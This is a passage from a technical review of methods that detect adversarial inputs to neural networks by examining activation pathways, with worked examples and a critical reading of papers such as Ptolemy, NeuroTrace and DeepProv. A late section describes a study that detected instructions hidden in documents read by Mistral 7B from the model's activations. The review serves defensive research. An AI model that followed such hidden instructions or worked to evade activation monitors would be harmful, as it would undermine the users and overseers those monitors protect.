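J_joint = Σₗ ωₗ·Jₗ − Σₗ ω′ₗ·J′ₗ, with every ωₗ ≥ 0 and ω′ₗ ≥ 0.

Here Jₗ and J′ₗ are the rank-1 and rank-2 similarities in layer l. A joint similarity below the threshold triggers an alarm. The example network has two layers of connections. With every weight set to 1/2, joint similarity equals the difference in the table above.

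Qiu and colleagues built the class paths from normal images alone, but they fitted the detector's weights on 10% of the adversarial examples pooled from all their attacks and tested on the other 90%. They state that the detector needs no knowledge of a specific attack, but in the main experiments this is true of the class paths and not of the complete detector. The fitting could adjust little, because each layer had only two weights and their signs were fixed in advance.

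The AUCs for untargeted attacks were as follows:

| Attack | LeNet, handwritten digits | AlexNet, ImageNet | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| BIM | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| JSMA | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| DeepFool | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats small FGSM steps, and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) limits how many pixels it changes. The 0.91 for DeepFool comes from the legend of the published plot, but the paper's text gives 0.92 as the lowest AUC on LeNet.

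An AUC of 0.86 means the detector ranks about one in seven pairs of normal and attacked images in the wrong order. This is clear evidence that attacks disturb the paths, but the detector is too weak for uses that require very few false alarms. BIM was the hardest attack to detect on both large classifiers. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to BIM repeatedly changing every pixel, which makes its rank-2 paths behave slightly differently. That explanation fits the example network, where a stronger perturbation removed the trace of the original class, but they did not test it separately.

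On AlexNet, they also tried several other kinds of abnormal input:

- A targeted Carlini–Wagner attack was easier to detect than the untargeted version, with an AUC of 0.94 compared with 0.86. Forcing a particular class requires a larger perturbation, which makes detection easier.
- An adversarial patch, a visible patch that changes the prediction on many different images, gave an AUC of 0.80 at a scale of 0.1 relative to the image and 0.90 at a scale of 0.5.
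- Randomly generated images gave an AUC of 0.91. On LeNet, the detector recognised 93.85% of such images.

Random images are an easy case of out-of-distribution data. A later section describes anomalies that classifiers label confidently and that have normal effective paths.

Qiu and colleagues tested the detector on unfamiliar attacks by training it on one attack, then adding others one at a time and measuring the AUC on all of them after each step. The detector generalised well to attacks not yet in its training data, on both AlexNet and ResNet-50, which makes the use of adversarial examples for fitting less worrying. However, several of the attacks are closely related. BIM applies FGSM repeatedly, for example, so good performance on one after training on the other is not very surprising.

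The same experiments compared effective paths with the critical data routing paths of Wang, Su and colleagues. Features from each method were tested with four kinds of detector, one linear and three that combine many decision trees. A routing path has 1,152 values on AlexNet and 15,104 on ResNet-50, whereas path similarity has two per layer. On AlexNet, the linear detector with path similarity beat the best routing-path detector, a random forest, on every attack except patches and random images. The advantage was largest for untargeted attacks, possibly because the routing-path features of these attacks and normal images nearly overlapped, as a two-dimensional plot showed.

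A detector with few features also needs less training data. The linear detector's AUC stabilised with about 100 training images on AlexNet and 400 on ResNet-50. A random forest performed better on ResNet-50 but needed around 2,500 images. The forest may have done better partly because it can learn combinations of layers that a weighted sum cannot represent.

The number of layers a detector needs depends on the classifier. Three were enough for most attacks on AlexNet, while on ResNet-50 the AUC stopped improving within ten.

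### Ptolemy

Even a partial effective path can take longer to extract than the classification itself. Ptolemy reduces the delay with simpler extraction rules and additional circuits on the chip that runs the classifier. It stores each path as a bitmask, with one bit per neuron: 1 if the neuron is in the path and 0 if it is not. To build a class path, it combines the masks of correctly classified images with a bitwise OR. At run time it does the following:

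1. Classify the input and extract its mask.
2. Load the stored mask of the predicted class.
3. Combine the two masks with a bitwise AND and count the ones to measure how similar they are.
4. Pass the similarity to a random forest of 100 decision trees, which labels the input normal or adversarial.

In the example network, the attacked input has the mask 01001, with the bits in the order x1, x2, h1, h2, h3. The class path of B has the same mask, so comparing the two does not reveal the attack. Ptolemy's published algorithm does not use the runner-up, so it has no other way to detect this attack.

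Extracting the pathway is the most computationally demanding step. The basic algorithm ranks every product that reaches a selected neuron, and in software it added an overhead of 15.4 times classification on AlexNet and 50.7 times on ResNet-50. Gan and colleagues therefore offer three ways to simplify it. The detector can use a fixed threshold φ, selecting every product above φ without ranking or summing them. It can work forwards, selecting the strongest neurons in each layer while the chip computes the next one. It can also skip some layers.

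Gan and colleagues compared four versions, all at θ = 0.5 where that setting applies. Times are multiples of the time for classification alone:

| Version | Direction and selection rule | AlexNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BwCu | Backwards, cumulative share θ | 12.3 | 195.4 |
| BwAb | Backwards, fixed threshold φ | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| FwAb | Forwards, fixed threshold φ | 1.02 | 2.1 |
| Hybrid | Backwards, θ in one half of the network and φ in the other | 1.7 | 47.3 |

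The forward version adds only 2% to the classification time on AlexNet because most of its work happens in parallel. It saves less energy because the chip still has to do the work, and it uses 16% more energy than classification alone. The additional circuits enlarge the chip by 5.2%. These figures come from a simulation based on a synthesised circuit design, not from a manufactured chip.

Skipping layers can make detection faster without changing the selection rule. On AlexNet, BwCu was almost as accurate with three layers as with all eight, and took 1.1 times as long as classification.

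Gan and colleagues use "accuracy" to mean AUC, averaged over the BIM, Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool, FGSM and JSMA attacks. On AlexNet, BwCu reached 0.94. The three backward versions outperformed the original effective-path detector by up to 0.02 and routing paths by up to 0.1. The forward version scored 0.03 below the effective-path detector. It keeps the most active neurons, but the removal experiments on vision transformers showed that these are often not the ones with the most impact.

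On ResNet-18, Ptolemy scored 0.14 to 0.16 higher than routing paths and at most 0.01 lower than the effective path. On ResNet-50, Ptolemy and the effective path were practically equal, at 0.900 and 0.898. Ptolemy's main benefit is therefore its speed, and its simpler comparison loses little or no accuracy.

For Ptolemy's baseline, the effective path, Gan and colleagues report an AUC of 0.94 against Carlini–Wagner on ImageNet. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier paper, in which Qiu and colleagues reported 0.86 for the untargeted attack on AlexNet and 0.94 for the targeted one. The newer test may have used targeted attacks, or a random forest instead of the weighted sum. Comparisons across the papers are not very informative, because the gap between 0.86 and 0.94 is four times Ptolemy's largest reported gain over the effective path.

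Raising θ above 0.5 lowered Ptolemy's AUC, although it had made almost no difference to the original detector. BwCu scored 0.86 at θ = 0.1, 0.94 at 0.5 and 0.91 at 0.9. Gan and colleagues attribute the decline to larger paths, which make the class paths overlap more. However, overlap between class paths does not reliably predict performance. The average similarity between class paths was 36.2% for AlexNet on ImageNet and 61.2% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but Ptolemy's AUC against Carlini–Wagner was nearly the same, at 0.95 and 0.96 respectively. This comparison is only suggestive because the classifiers also differ in other ways.

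These results are for fixed attacks. Gan and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, covered in a later section.

### Monitoring the neurons relevant to each class

The detector in *Can the state of relevant neurons in a deep neural networks serve* also depends on the predicted class, but it does not trace a path for each input. Instead, it selects a few relevant channels per class in advance and checks their activations. To choose them, the researchers summarise each training image as a list of channel responses, scaled so that layers with many channels do not dominate. They then solve

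min ‖XᵀW − Lᵀ‖², with ‖w_c‖₁ ≤ μ for every class c.

Each column of X contains one image's channel responses, and L contains the images' labels. Each column w_c of W contains the weights that predict class c from the channel responses. The limit μ on the total size of these weights forces most of them to zero, and the channels with non-zero weights are the relevant ones. A lower μ selects fewer channels. In a DenseNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a μ of 10 selected between 0.3% and 0.9% of the 3,272 channels for each class.

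The researchers repeat the selection on attacked images that the network assigns to the class and keep the channels that appear in both sets. They then train a random forest of 1,000 trees to tell normal from attacked images by these channels' activations. For each input, the detector sets all channels to zero except those relevant to the predicted class.

The effect of using the predicted class is large. The table shows the share of normal and attacked images that the detector labelled correctly on DenseNet, with μ = 10 and equal numbers of each:

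| Attack | With the predicted class | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.4% | 86.4% |
| JSMA | 92.6% | 86.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 87.9% | 72.1% |

An activation that is normal for one class can be abnormal for another, and a detector that ignores the predicted class has to learn this distinction from the activations alone. Using attacked images to select the channels made little difference to accuracy, which was 95.3%, 93.4% and 87.8% when the researchers selected them using only normal images. Either way, the random forest needs attacked images for training.

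In another test, with stronger attacks and only 100 attacked images of each kind, a version with μ = 20 scored 94% on FGSM, 95.1% on JSMA and 82% on Carlini–Wagner, with about 14% false alarms on Carlini–Wagner. Network Invariant Checking, a 2019 detector that models activations in every layer, scored 100%, 96% and 94% on the same attacks. Using only a small selection of channels therefore loses some accuracy, most of all against Carlini–Wagner, which is designed to change the image as little as possible.

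The researchers also measured how far each image's activations were from the centre of its predicted class. Attacked images were close to this centre, much closer than images that the network assigned to other classes. This pattern held for the relevant channels but disappeared for randomly chosen ones. An attacked image therefore broadly resembles members of its new class, and the random forest has to use finer differences to detect it. This is consistent with the example network, where the attacked input has the normal path of class B and only the runner-up differs from normal.

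### Following an input from layer to layer

Distance to a class can also be measured in every layer, which shows where an input changes sides. An attacked photograph of a dog still resembles other dogs in the early layers, since few of its pixels have changed much. By the last layer it has to resemble the wrong class. Katzir and Elovici (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces*, built a detector that looks for this late change:

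1. Run normal images through the classifier and compress the activations in each layer to at most 100 numbers.
2. For each layer, label an image by the classes of its five nearest neighbours among these normal images.
3. Estimate the probability Pᵢ that a normal image's label changes between layer i − 1 and layer i.
4. For a new image, add log Pᵢ for each layer where the label changes and log(1 − Pᵢ) for each layer where it stays the same. Raise an alarm if the total is too low.

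Suppose a network has four layers, and the label changes between successive layers with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.01. A normal image labelled cat, dog, dog, dog has a total of log 0.4 + log 0.9 + log 0.99 = −1.03. An attacked image labelled dog, dog, dog, ship has a total of log 0.6 + log 0.9 + log 0.01 = −5.22. Each image's label changes once, but the attacked image's label changes at the last layer, where changes are much rarer. The total doesn't depend on which classes are involved, so a late change from cat to dog counts the same as one from cat to ship, even though similar classes are easier to confuse.

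The detector reached an AUC of 0.91 on handwritten digits and 0.92 on CIFAR-10 against targeted Carlini–Wagner attacks. On CIFAR-10, its score had almost no correlation with perturbation size (0.009). This suggests that the detector responds to the change of class and not simply to a visible disturbance, although all the attacks used the same method and settings.

On CIFAR-10, the classifier gets 6.3% of all normal images wrong, but it gets 30–40% wrong among the normal images that set off false alarms. Misclassified images often change labels late in the network, much as attacked ones do. When misclassified images are left out, the AUC rises to 0.95, the figure Katzir and Elovici give in their abstract. Many of the false alarms would count as correct if the goal were to find unreliable classifications rather than attacks.

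The labels record only the nearest class in each layer, not how near it was. The detector in *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) instead measures the distance from each face to a representative point for each of the 500 identities, in 16 parts of the network. A second neural network uses these 8,000 distances to decide whether the face has been attacked. The distances retain much more information than the labels, but a detector with 8,000 inputs can also more easily overfit to the attacks in its training data.

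Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, follow a simpler version of the same idea. For every block of layers l and class c, they average the activations of the training images and scale the result to length 1, which gives a class centre μₗ,c. The centres of one class across all blocks form what they call its layer-wise feature path. The score of an input with activations hₗ is

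S = max over c of Σₗ ωₗ · cos(hₗ, μₗ,c),

where cos is the cosine similarity. It equals 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction, whatever their size. A normal image should stay close to one class in every block. An attacked image moves from one class to another, so no single class matches it throughout, and its highest total is lower. Sun and colleagues leave out the last blocks, where every image ends up close to some class centre.

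For example, if three blocks each have a weight of 1/3 and a normal image has similarities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 to its class in those blocks, its score is 0.8. If an attacked image has similarities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 to its original class and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 to the new one, the weighted totals are 0.47 for the original class and 0.53 for the new one, so its score is 0.53.

Sun and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10 images attacked with AutoPGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, which could change each pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The detector caught 80.28% of the attacked images on a ResNet-20 classifier and reached a detection accuracy of 82.8% on ResNet-18. They chose the threshold that best separated the clean images from the attacked ones, although they say the method uses no prior information about attacks. In practice the attacked images would not be available,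 so the detection rate could be lower.

The paper does not give a false positive rate, but its classification results set a minimum. When the detector flags an image, Sun and colleagues discard the classifier's answer and let three middle blocks vote, each for the class with the nearest centre. Unflagged images keep their original labels. The accuracies were as follows:

| Classifier | Method | Clean images | Attacked images |
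|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Ordinary training | 92.03% | 4.91% |
| ResNet-20 | Layer-wise feature paths | 82.77% | 44.17% |
| ResNet-20 | Adversarial training | 77.64% | 52.94% |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary training | 92.24% | 4.90% |
| ResNet-18 | Layer-wise feature paths | 80.01% | 46.10% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial training | 78.48% | 50.74% |

Clean accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on ResNet-20 and 12.2 on ResNet-18. Only flagged images can lose a correct label, so the detector must have flagged at least 9.3% and 12.2% of the clean images. The true rates are probably higher, because the vote would still have labeled some of the flagged clean images correctly. A system that receives mostly clean images would therefore lose far more correct answers than it gained.

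The middle blocks often retained enough information about the original class to identify it after the attack had changed the final prediction, much as the runner-up does in the effective-path detector. But the comparison with adversarial training favours the new method, because AutoPGD targeted only the classifier's final output and not the vote in the middle blocks. An adversarially trained classifier has no such second stage. The 44% and 46% accuracies were measured under this fixed attack and may not hold against an attacker who knows about the vote and targets the middle blocks too.

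## Classifying the whole graph of activations

Class paths and layer-by-layer comparisons summarise a pathway with a hand-written rule. Another approach records each input's activations and the connections between them as a graph, and trains a second neural network to find differences between the graphs. *DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) calls each graph an inference provenance graph, modelled on the provenance graphs that security analysts build from a computer's logs to reconstruct an intrusion.

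### What the graph stores

In NeuroTrace, Ben Hmida and Khan build the graph of one input as follows:

1. Run the classifier and record the activations in each layer.
2. Create one node per neuron in fully connected layers and one per channel in convolutional layers. Each node stores the mean of its activations, their L2 norm, the sparsity ratio, and the number and type of its layer.
3. Keep only the nodes whose activation is at least as large as a threshold τ.
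4. Add an edge wherever one remaining node feeds another. The edge stores the weight of the connection, or a combined value for all the weights between two channels. Steps that have no weights, such as pooling, get edges with a value of 1.

With τ = 0.1, and with the inputs and class scores counted as nodes, the example network gives these graphs:

| Input | Hidden nodes and their activations | Edges present |
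|---|---|---|
| Normal A | h1: 0.8, h2: 0.2 | 7 of 9 |
| Attacked A | h1: 0.4, h2: 0.2, h3: 0.6 | 9 of 9 |
| Normal B | h2: 0.2, h3: 3.0 | 6 of 9 |

The edge weights are the same for every input, and the classifier's wiring determines all the edges once the active nodes are known. The graph therefore holds no more information about the input than a list of the activations. It may still help because the second network does not have to learn from examples which neurons feed into which.

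### From a graph to a score

In each round of a graph neural network, every node updates its features using those of its neighbours, so after three rounds a node's features can depend on nodes three steps away. NeuroTrace uses three rounds of a design called GraphSAGE, which averages the neighbours' features. It then averages the final features over all nodes and converts the result into a probability that the input is adversarial, which it uses as the detection score.

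A single round on the example network already produces a useful signal. Suppose each class score averages the activations of the hidden nodes that feed it:

| Input | Average at the winning class | Average at the losing class |
|---|---|---|
| Normal A | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Attacked A | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Normal B | 1.6 | 0.2 |

The losing class has a higher average on the attacked input because h1 still feeds score A. The effective-path detector finds the same trace when it compares the runner-up's path with its class path. However, a detector could find this trace without using edges, by checking whether h1 and h3 are both active.

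It is unclear how much NeuroTrace uses the weights on the edges. The update rule that Ben Hmida and Khan print is

h_v ← σ(AGG{h_u : u is a neighbour of v}),

where h_v holds the features of node v, AGG is the average and σ is a ReLU. The rule contains no weights, so a strong connection counts as much as a weak one. In a fully connected layer, moreover, every neuron has the same active neighbours and would receive the same average. If the software follows the printed rule, the edges between such layers supply little more than layer averages. The code that Ben Hmida and Khan released adds to the uncertainty. It saves its model under a name ending in "hgt", the usual abbreviation for a heterogeneous graph transformer, which is a different design from GraphSAGE.

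### CIGA and DeepProv

Two earlier systems also classify graphs of activations. Fei Zhang and colleagues published the more selective one, CIGA, in 2024. According to Ben Hmida and colleagues, CIGA uses relevance scores to select the nodes that matter for classifying normal inputs. It then trains one-class classifiers, which need no examples of attacks because they learn what normal graphs look like and flag anything that does not fit.

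Selecting nodes by relevance makes the graph smaller but can discard evidence. In the example network, a graph of the nodes relevant to score B would omit h1 on the attacked input, as the effective path does.

DeepProv keeps every active neuron in its graph. Ben Hmida and colleagues applied it to image classifiers and malware detectors, and found that attacks changed how strongly and how often neurons were active. They report that their graph neural networks distinguished the graphs of normal inputs from those of attacked inputs with 99% accuracy, but give no breakdown by classifier or attack.

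They then examined which nodes the graph network relied on. For an 18-layer CIFAR-10 classifier under the Square attack, about 80% of the influential nodes were influential only in attacked graphs. This describes how the graph network recognises an attack, but the same neurons may not be the ones that mislead the image classifier.

DeepProv's main purpose is to repair the classifier while it runs, without changing its weights. It switches off neurons that are active only under attack, and moves the activations of other selected neurons towards a typical normal value. That value is hard to choose when a neuron's normal activation differs between classes. In the example network, h3 is 0 on the normal A input and 3 on the normal B input, so its average is 1.5. Setting h3 to 1.5 on the normal A input would raise score B from 0.2 to 3.2 and make a correct prediction wrong.

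Ben Hmida and colleagues had a similar difficulty with the 18-layer classifier, which they attributed to its large number of parameters and the variety of its activations. They added an attack detector so that the repair would apply only to suspicious inputs. With the detector and repair together, accuracy under PGD rose from 3.14% to 63.29%, while accuracy on normal images fell from 87.94% to 84.67%. The printed repair formula contradicts the description of the repair, because it moves an activation that starts below its typical value further away from that value.

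The repairs also give some evidence that FGSM and PGD disturb a classifier for handwritten digits in similar ways, and that APGD-DLR, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, may disturb it differently. The classifier's accuracy under FGSM was 5.89% without repair. Repairs derived from FGSM raised it to 73.1% and repairs derived from PGD raised it to 73.76%, but repairs derived from APGD-DLR raised it only to 9.16%.

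### NeuroTrace on CIFAR-10

Ben Hmida and Khan tested NeuroTrace on ResNet-20, a 20-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, with six attacks. FGSM, PGD and APGD-DLR are white-box attacks. The others count as black-box attacks: Square, SPSA, which searches for a perturbation without using gradients, and the structure invariant transformation (SIT), which the paper also calls SIA. For each attack they trained a detector on 800 normal and 800 attacked graphs and tested it on 200 of each:

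| Attack | Access | AUC | Detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | White-box | 0.9945 | 91.0% |
| PGD | White-box | 0.9956 | 90.5% |
| APGD-DLR | White-box | 0.9968 | 89.0% |
| Square | Black-box | 0.9985 | 98.0% |
| SPSA | Black-box | 0.9988 | 97.0% |
| SIT | Black-box | 0.9998 | 99.0% |

The AUCs differ by only about half a percentage point, but at a 1% false-alarm rate the detectors missed 9% to 11% of the white-box attacks and 1% to 3% of the black-box ones. Black-box attacks may have to disturb the image less efficiently, which would leave more for a detector to find. Ben Hmida and Khan did not test this explanation.

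A single detector trained on all six attacks did even better, catching at least 199 of the 200 attacked images for each attack and raising no false alarms on 200 normal images. This shows that one detector can handle several known attacks, but as Ben Hmida and Khan point out, it doesn't show whether the detector would catch unknown ones. With so few normal images, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level.

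The near-perfect scores may also slightly overstate performance on new images, because they may come from the same graphs that determined when to stop training. Developers normally train a detector on one set of examples, use a second to decide when to stop, and test it on a third. The 800 and 200 graphs per class leave no room for a third set, and Ben Hmida and Khan released their graphs in training and validation folders only.

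### Transfer to other kinds of attack

The most informative experiment trained the detector on white-box attacks and tested it on black-box attacks, and then the reverse. The published percentages are all consistent with a test on 30 normal and 30 attacked graphs per attack. Ben Hmida and Khan do not state this number, so the counts below are an inference:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUC | Attacks caught | False alarms |
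|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box attacks | FGSM | 1.0000 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Black-box attacks | PGD | 0.9989 | 28 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Black-box attacks | APGD-DLR | 1.0000 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| White-box attacks | Square | 0.9989 | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| White-box attacks | SPSA | 0.9978 | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| White-box attacks | SIT | 1.0000 | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

The detector clearly recognises attacks that were missing from its training data, but the rates are imprecise because there are so few images. A detector with a true detection rate of about 90% could still catch 30 attacks out of 30. A single false alarm in 30 images is already a rate of 3.3%, so the detection rates that the paper lists for 1% false alarms are rates at no false alarms.

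The two groups of attacks also have some similarity in method, since SIT uses gradients much as PGD does. SIT cuts the image into blocks, alters each block at random, for example by flipping or shifting it, and averages the gradients over many such versions. It counts as a black-box attack because the perturbation is meant to transfer to classifiers the attacker cannot inspect.

All six attacks also used the same perturbation budget of 0.3, about ten times the budget Sun and colleagues used to test their layer-wise feature paths. The detector may therefore have learned partly to recognize heavily disturbed images. Testing it on normal images with random noise of the same size would help to check this, because the noise disturbs the activations but is not designed to cause a particular error. Ben Hmida and Khan report no such test. Sperl (2023), in *Defending Neural Networks with Activation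 Analysis*, included noisy normal images when he tested dense-layer analysis, a detector based on the activations of fully connected layers.

### The comparison with CIGA

CIGA is the only other detector in the NeuroTrace experiments. The published detection rates on CIFAR-10 are:

| Attack | CIGA | NeuroTrace |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.49% | 99.75% |
| PGD | 90.09% | 99.75% |
| APGD-DLR | 90.01% | 99.75% |
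| SPSA | 93.56% | 98.89% |
| SIT | 95.62% | 98.33% |
| Square | 94.16% | 98.61% |

NeuroTrace appears to miss far fewer attacks, especially for PGD and APGD-DLR. But these figures are given without false positive rates, and a detector can catch more attacks by raising more alarms. The NeuroTrace figures also seem to mix different measures. The 99.75% for FGSM, PGD and APGD-DLR matches the overall accuracy of the detector trained on all six attacks, but that detector's detection rate was 99.5%. The 98.89% for SPSA and 98.61% for Square match no other published result.

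The two methods also learned from different data. NeuroTrace used examples of attacks, while a one-class classifier uses only normal inputs. Better results for NeuroTrace could therefore come from its training data, its fuller graph, or both.

### Malware classifiers

Ben Hmida and Khan also tested two fully connected classifiers that sort Windows programs into malicious and harmless ones. One uses EMBER, a collection of features extracted from program files, and the other uses records of what programs did while running in an isolated environment. In both cases, the attack altered the features of a malicious program so that the classifier would label it harmless.

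For both classifiers, NeuroTrace has a reported AUC of 100% but a detection rate of 0% at a 1% false alarm rate. These figures cannot both be right, because an AUC of 100% means that some threshold catches every attack without any false alarms. Ben Hmida and Khan explain that the curve becomes degenerate when attacks and normal inputs separate perfectly, so the 0% is probably an artefact of how the software reads the curve.

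The perfect separation is less impressive because each classifier was tested against only one attack. According to Ben Hmida and colleagues, who used attacks with the same names for DeepProv, both attacks keep adding features until the classifier's prediction changes. A simple detector that looked for unusual combinations of input features might also find such programs, without examining the classifier's activations.

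### Time and storage

NeuroTrace's speed is unclear because the paper's figures differ by a factor of about a thousand. The description of the method gives 15 to 25 milliseconds per image on ResNet-20 with batching, while the table of measured costs gives averages of 16 to 21 seconds from start to finish. The slower figures are probably closer to what a user would experience, since the discussion of the table also gives tens of seconds per graph. At 16 seconds each, extracting the 1,600 training graphs for a single attack takes about seven hours.

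The storage figures also conflict. Each CIFAR-10 graph takes 0.5 to 2 MB according to the description, but 5.3 MB according to the table. At 5.3 MB, a million graphs would take 5.3 terabytes. Ben Hmida and Khan therefore recommend the current version for offline audits and incident investigations, where a delay is acceptable.

In the same table, the average graph has 2,330 nodes for each of FGSM, PGD and Square, and the average number of edges differs by less than 0.2%. Counting nodes or edges therefore would not distinguish these attacks from one another. The table does not list normal graphs separately, so it does not show whether a count could distinguish attacked images from normal ones.

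### What the connections add

Ben Hmida and Khan argue that the graph captures dependencies between layers that are missed by measures applied to each layer separately. Their experiments do not test this claim, because they did not check whether detection got worse without the edges or compare NeuroTrace with a detector that does not use a graph. They refer readers to an "Appendix X" for tests of the threshold τ and of other graph networks, but the paper has no such appendix.

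Dense-layer analysis would be a natural baseline for NeuroTrace. Like NeuroTrace, the detector Sperl describes learns from attacked examples, but it receives the activations without the connections. Training both detectors on the same images, with activations from the same layers, would show what the graph contributes.

Some layer-local detectors are much simpler. Rezaei (2026), in *Statistical Characterization of Deep Neural Network Intermediate Activations for Adversarial Attacks Detection*, calculates a single number from one layer. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the layer's weights into directions and ranks them by how strongly the layer passes them on. The detector then measures how much of the activation lies in the 100 weakest directions, the tail:

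E(x) = Σᵢ (vᵢ · a)²,

where a is the list of activations entering the layer and the vᵢ are the tail directions. High tail energy means that the input has produced a large signal which the layer mostly ignores. The measure uses the weights of a single layer and does not follow the signal through the network.

In the example network, raising h1 by 2, lowering h2 by 2 and raising h3 by 1 leaves both class scores unchanged, so the scores don't depend on the direction (2, −2, 1)/3. The energy in this direction is 0.16 for the normal A input, 0.11 for the attacked input and 0.75 for the normal B input. A detector that flags high tail energy would miss this attack.

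On real classifiers, the results varied greatly with the attack and the layer. Rezaei tested two wide residual networks, with 28 and 70 layers, on CIFAR-100. The attacks were the four components of AutoAttack: an untargeted and a targeted version of AutoPGD, a targeted search for the nearest decision boundary (FAB), and Square. The AUCs in selected layers were:

| Classifier | Layer | Untargeted AutoPGD | Targeted AutoPGD | FAB | Square |
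|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 layers | 2 | 0.566 | 0.592 | 0.501 | 0.628 |
| 28 layers | 7 | 0.887 | 0.961 | 0.535 | 0.553 |
| 28 layers | 28 | 1.000 | 0.430 | 0.311 | 0.277 |
| 70 layers | 18 | 0.911 | 0.990 | 0.564 | 0.528 |

Tail energy in a middle layer detects AutoPGD well but is close to chance for FAB and Square. In the last layer, images attacked with Square usually have less tail energy than normal ones, which gives an AUC of 0.277. Flagging low values instead of high ones would raise this AUC to 0.723, but the detector would then miss untargeted AutoPGD, which increases the energy.

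The method again misses many attacks despite a high AUC. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it caught only about 38% of targeted AutoPGD attacks at layer 7 of the smaller network, where its AUC was 0.961, and about 75% at layer 18 of the larger network. For untargeted AutoPGD, the detection rates were only 12% and 14%.

The signal nearly disappeared in an adversarially trained 28-layer network. This fits the earlier finding that adversarial training makes neurons less sensitive to attacks. Ben Hmida and Khan do not report a test on an adversarially trained classifier, so it is unknown whether the graph would still reveal attacks on one.

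NeuroTrace detected the Square attack almost perfectly, while tail energy hardly detected it at all. This comparison doesn't show that the connections made the difference, because NeuroTrace also trained on attacked examples, used activations from the whole network, and was tested on a different classifier and dataset.

### Shuffling the neurons

Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, tested more directly whether the relation between layers carries information. They studied language models rather than image classifiers, and their attacks were instructions hidden in a document the model read. For each input to Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, they plotted each neuron in a layer as a point, with its activation on the horizontal axis and the activation of the same-numbered neuron in the next layer on the vertical axis.

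Most points lay near a diagonal line, because activations change little from one layer to the next. Neurons whose activations changed more lay away from the line, and the points sometimes formed loops. Fay and colleagues measured these loops with persistent homology, a method that gradually connects points at increasing distances and records when each loop appears and when it fills in. The longer the loops last in total, the more complex the pattern. In the first layers, clean inputs had more complex patterns on average than attacked ones. The order reversed in deeper layers, and the difference between the two groups became large starting around layer 12.

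The researchers then shuffled the numbering of the neurons at random and repeated the measurement. The difference between clean and attacked inputs disappeared. Shuffling changes how activations in one layer are paired with those in the next, but it preserves each layer's average, maximum and number of inactive neurons, so such statistics alone cannot explain the difference.

These statistics don't depend on which neuron has which activation. In the example network, swapping the activations of h1 and h3 on the normal A input changes the hidden layer from (0.8, 0.2, 0) to (0, 0.2, 0.8). The sparsity, total and largest activation stay the same, but the scores change from 1.0 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 1.8, which reverses the prediction.

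The control supports the conclusion that it matters which neuron has which activation, but not the stronger conclusion by Fay and colleagues that the effect relies on specific pathways from neuron to neuron. A detector can tell which neuron has which activation from a single layer, without information about how layers relate to each other. In the same study, a simple linear classifier trained only on the activations of one layer distinguished clean from attacked inputs with 99.5% accuracy in the first layer and 100% in the four later layers tested.

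The loop measurements are also averages over 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked inputs, so they give no detection rate. Another analysis in the study distinguished clean from attacked data perfectly, but it classified groups of 4,096 inputs. Its accuracy cannot be compared with that of a detector that classifies single inputs.

Researchers could isolate the effect of the connections by keeping every node and activation in the NeuroTrace graphs, rewiring the edges at random in the same way for all inputs, and retraining the detector. If it then performed worse, the true connections would be contributing something. Otherwise, the activations alone would explain its success. Ben Hmida and Khan list experiments that separate the roles of nodes and edges as future work.

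## Abnormal pathways without an attack

Most of the experiments so far compared attacked inputs with clean ones. But the detectors respond to unusual activations, so a new kind of object, a faulty camera or an ordinary but ambiguous input can also trigger an alarm.

### Pathway, input and prediction

A pathway is unusual if few or no training inputs of the predicted class produced a similar one. An input is unusual if it comes from an attack, a faulty recording, or a source or category missing from the training data. A prediction is wrong if it differs from the true class. Any of these can occur without the others, and the example network has a case for each of the eight combinations. In the table, a pathway counts as usual if it has the same active neurons as the normal input of the predicted class, which are h1 and h2 for A and h2 and h3 for B.

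| Input | True class | Prediction | Active neurons | Unusual pathway | Unusual input | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.2), unaltered | A | A | h1, h2 | no | no | no |
| (0.7, 0.4), unaltered | B | B | all | yes | no | no |
| (0.2, 5.0), from a faulty sensor | B | B | h2, h3 | no | yes | no |
| (0.3, 0.9), unaltered | A | B | h2, h3 | no | no | yes |
| (0.9, 0.3), attacked with ε = 0.1 | A | A | all | yes | yes | no |
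| (0.8, 0.4), unaltered | A | B | all | yes | no | yes |
| (0.6, 0.6), attacked with ε = 0.4 | A | B | h2, h3 | no | yes | yes |
| (0.8, 0.4), attacked with ε = 0.2 | A | B | all | yes | yes | yes |

The input (0.8, 0.4) appears twice because an ordinary member of A could have the same values as the attacked input, and no detector could tell the two apart. An alarm is right in both cases if the aim is to find wrong predictions, but only for the attacked input if the aim is to find attacks.

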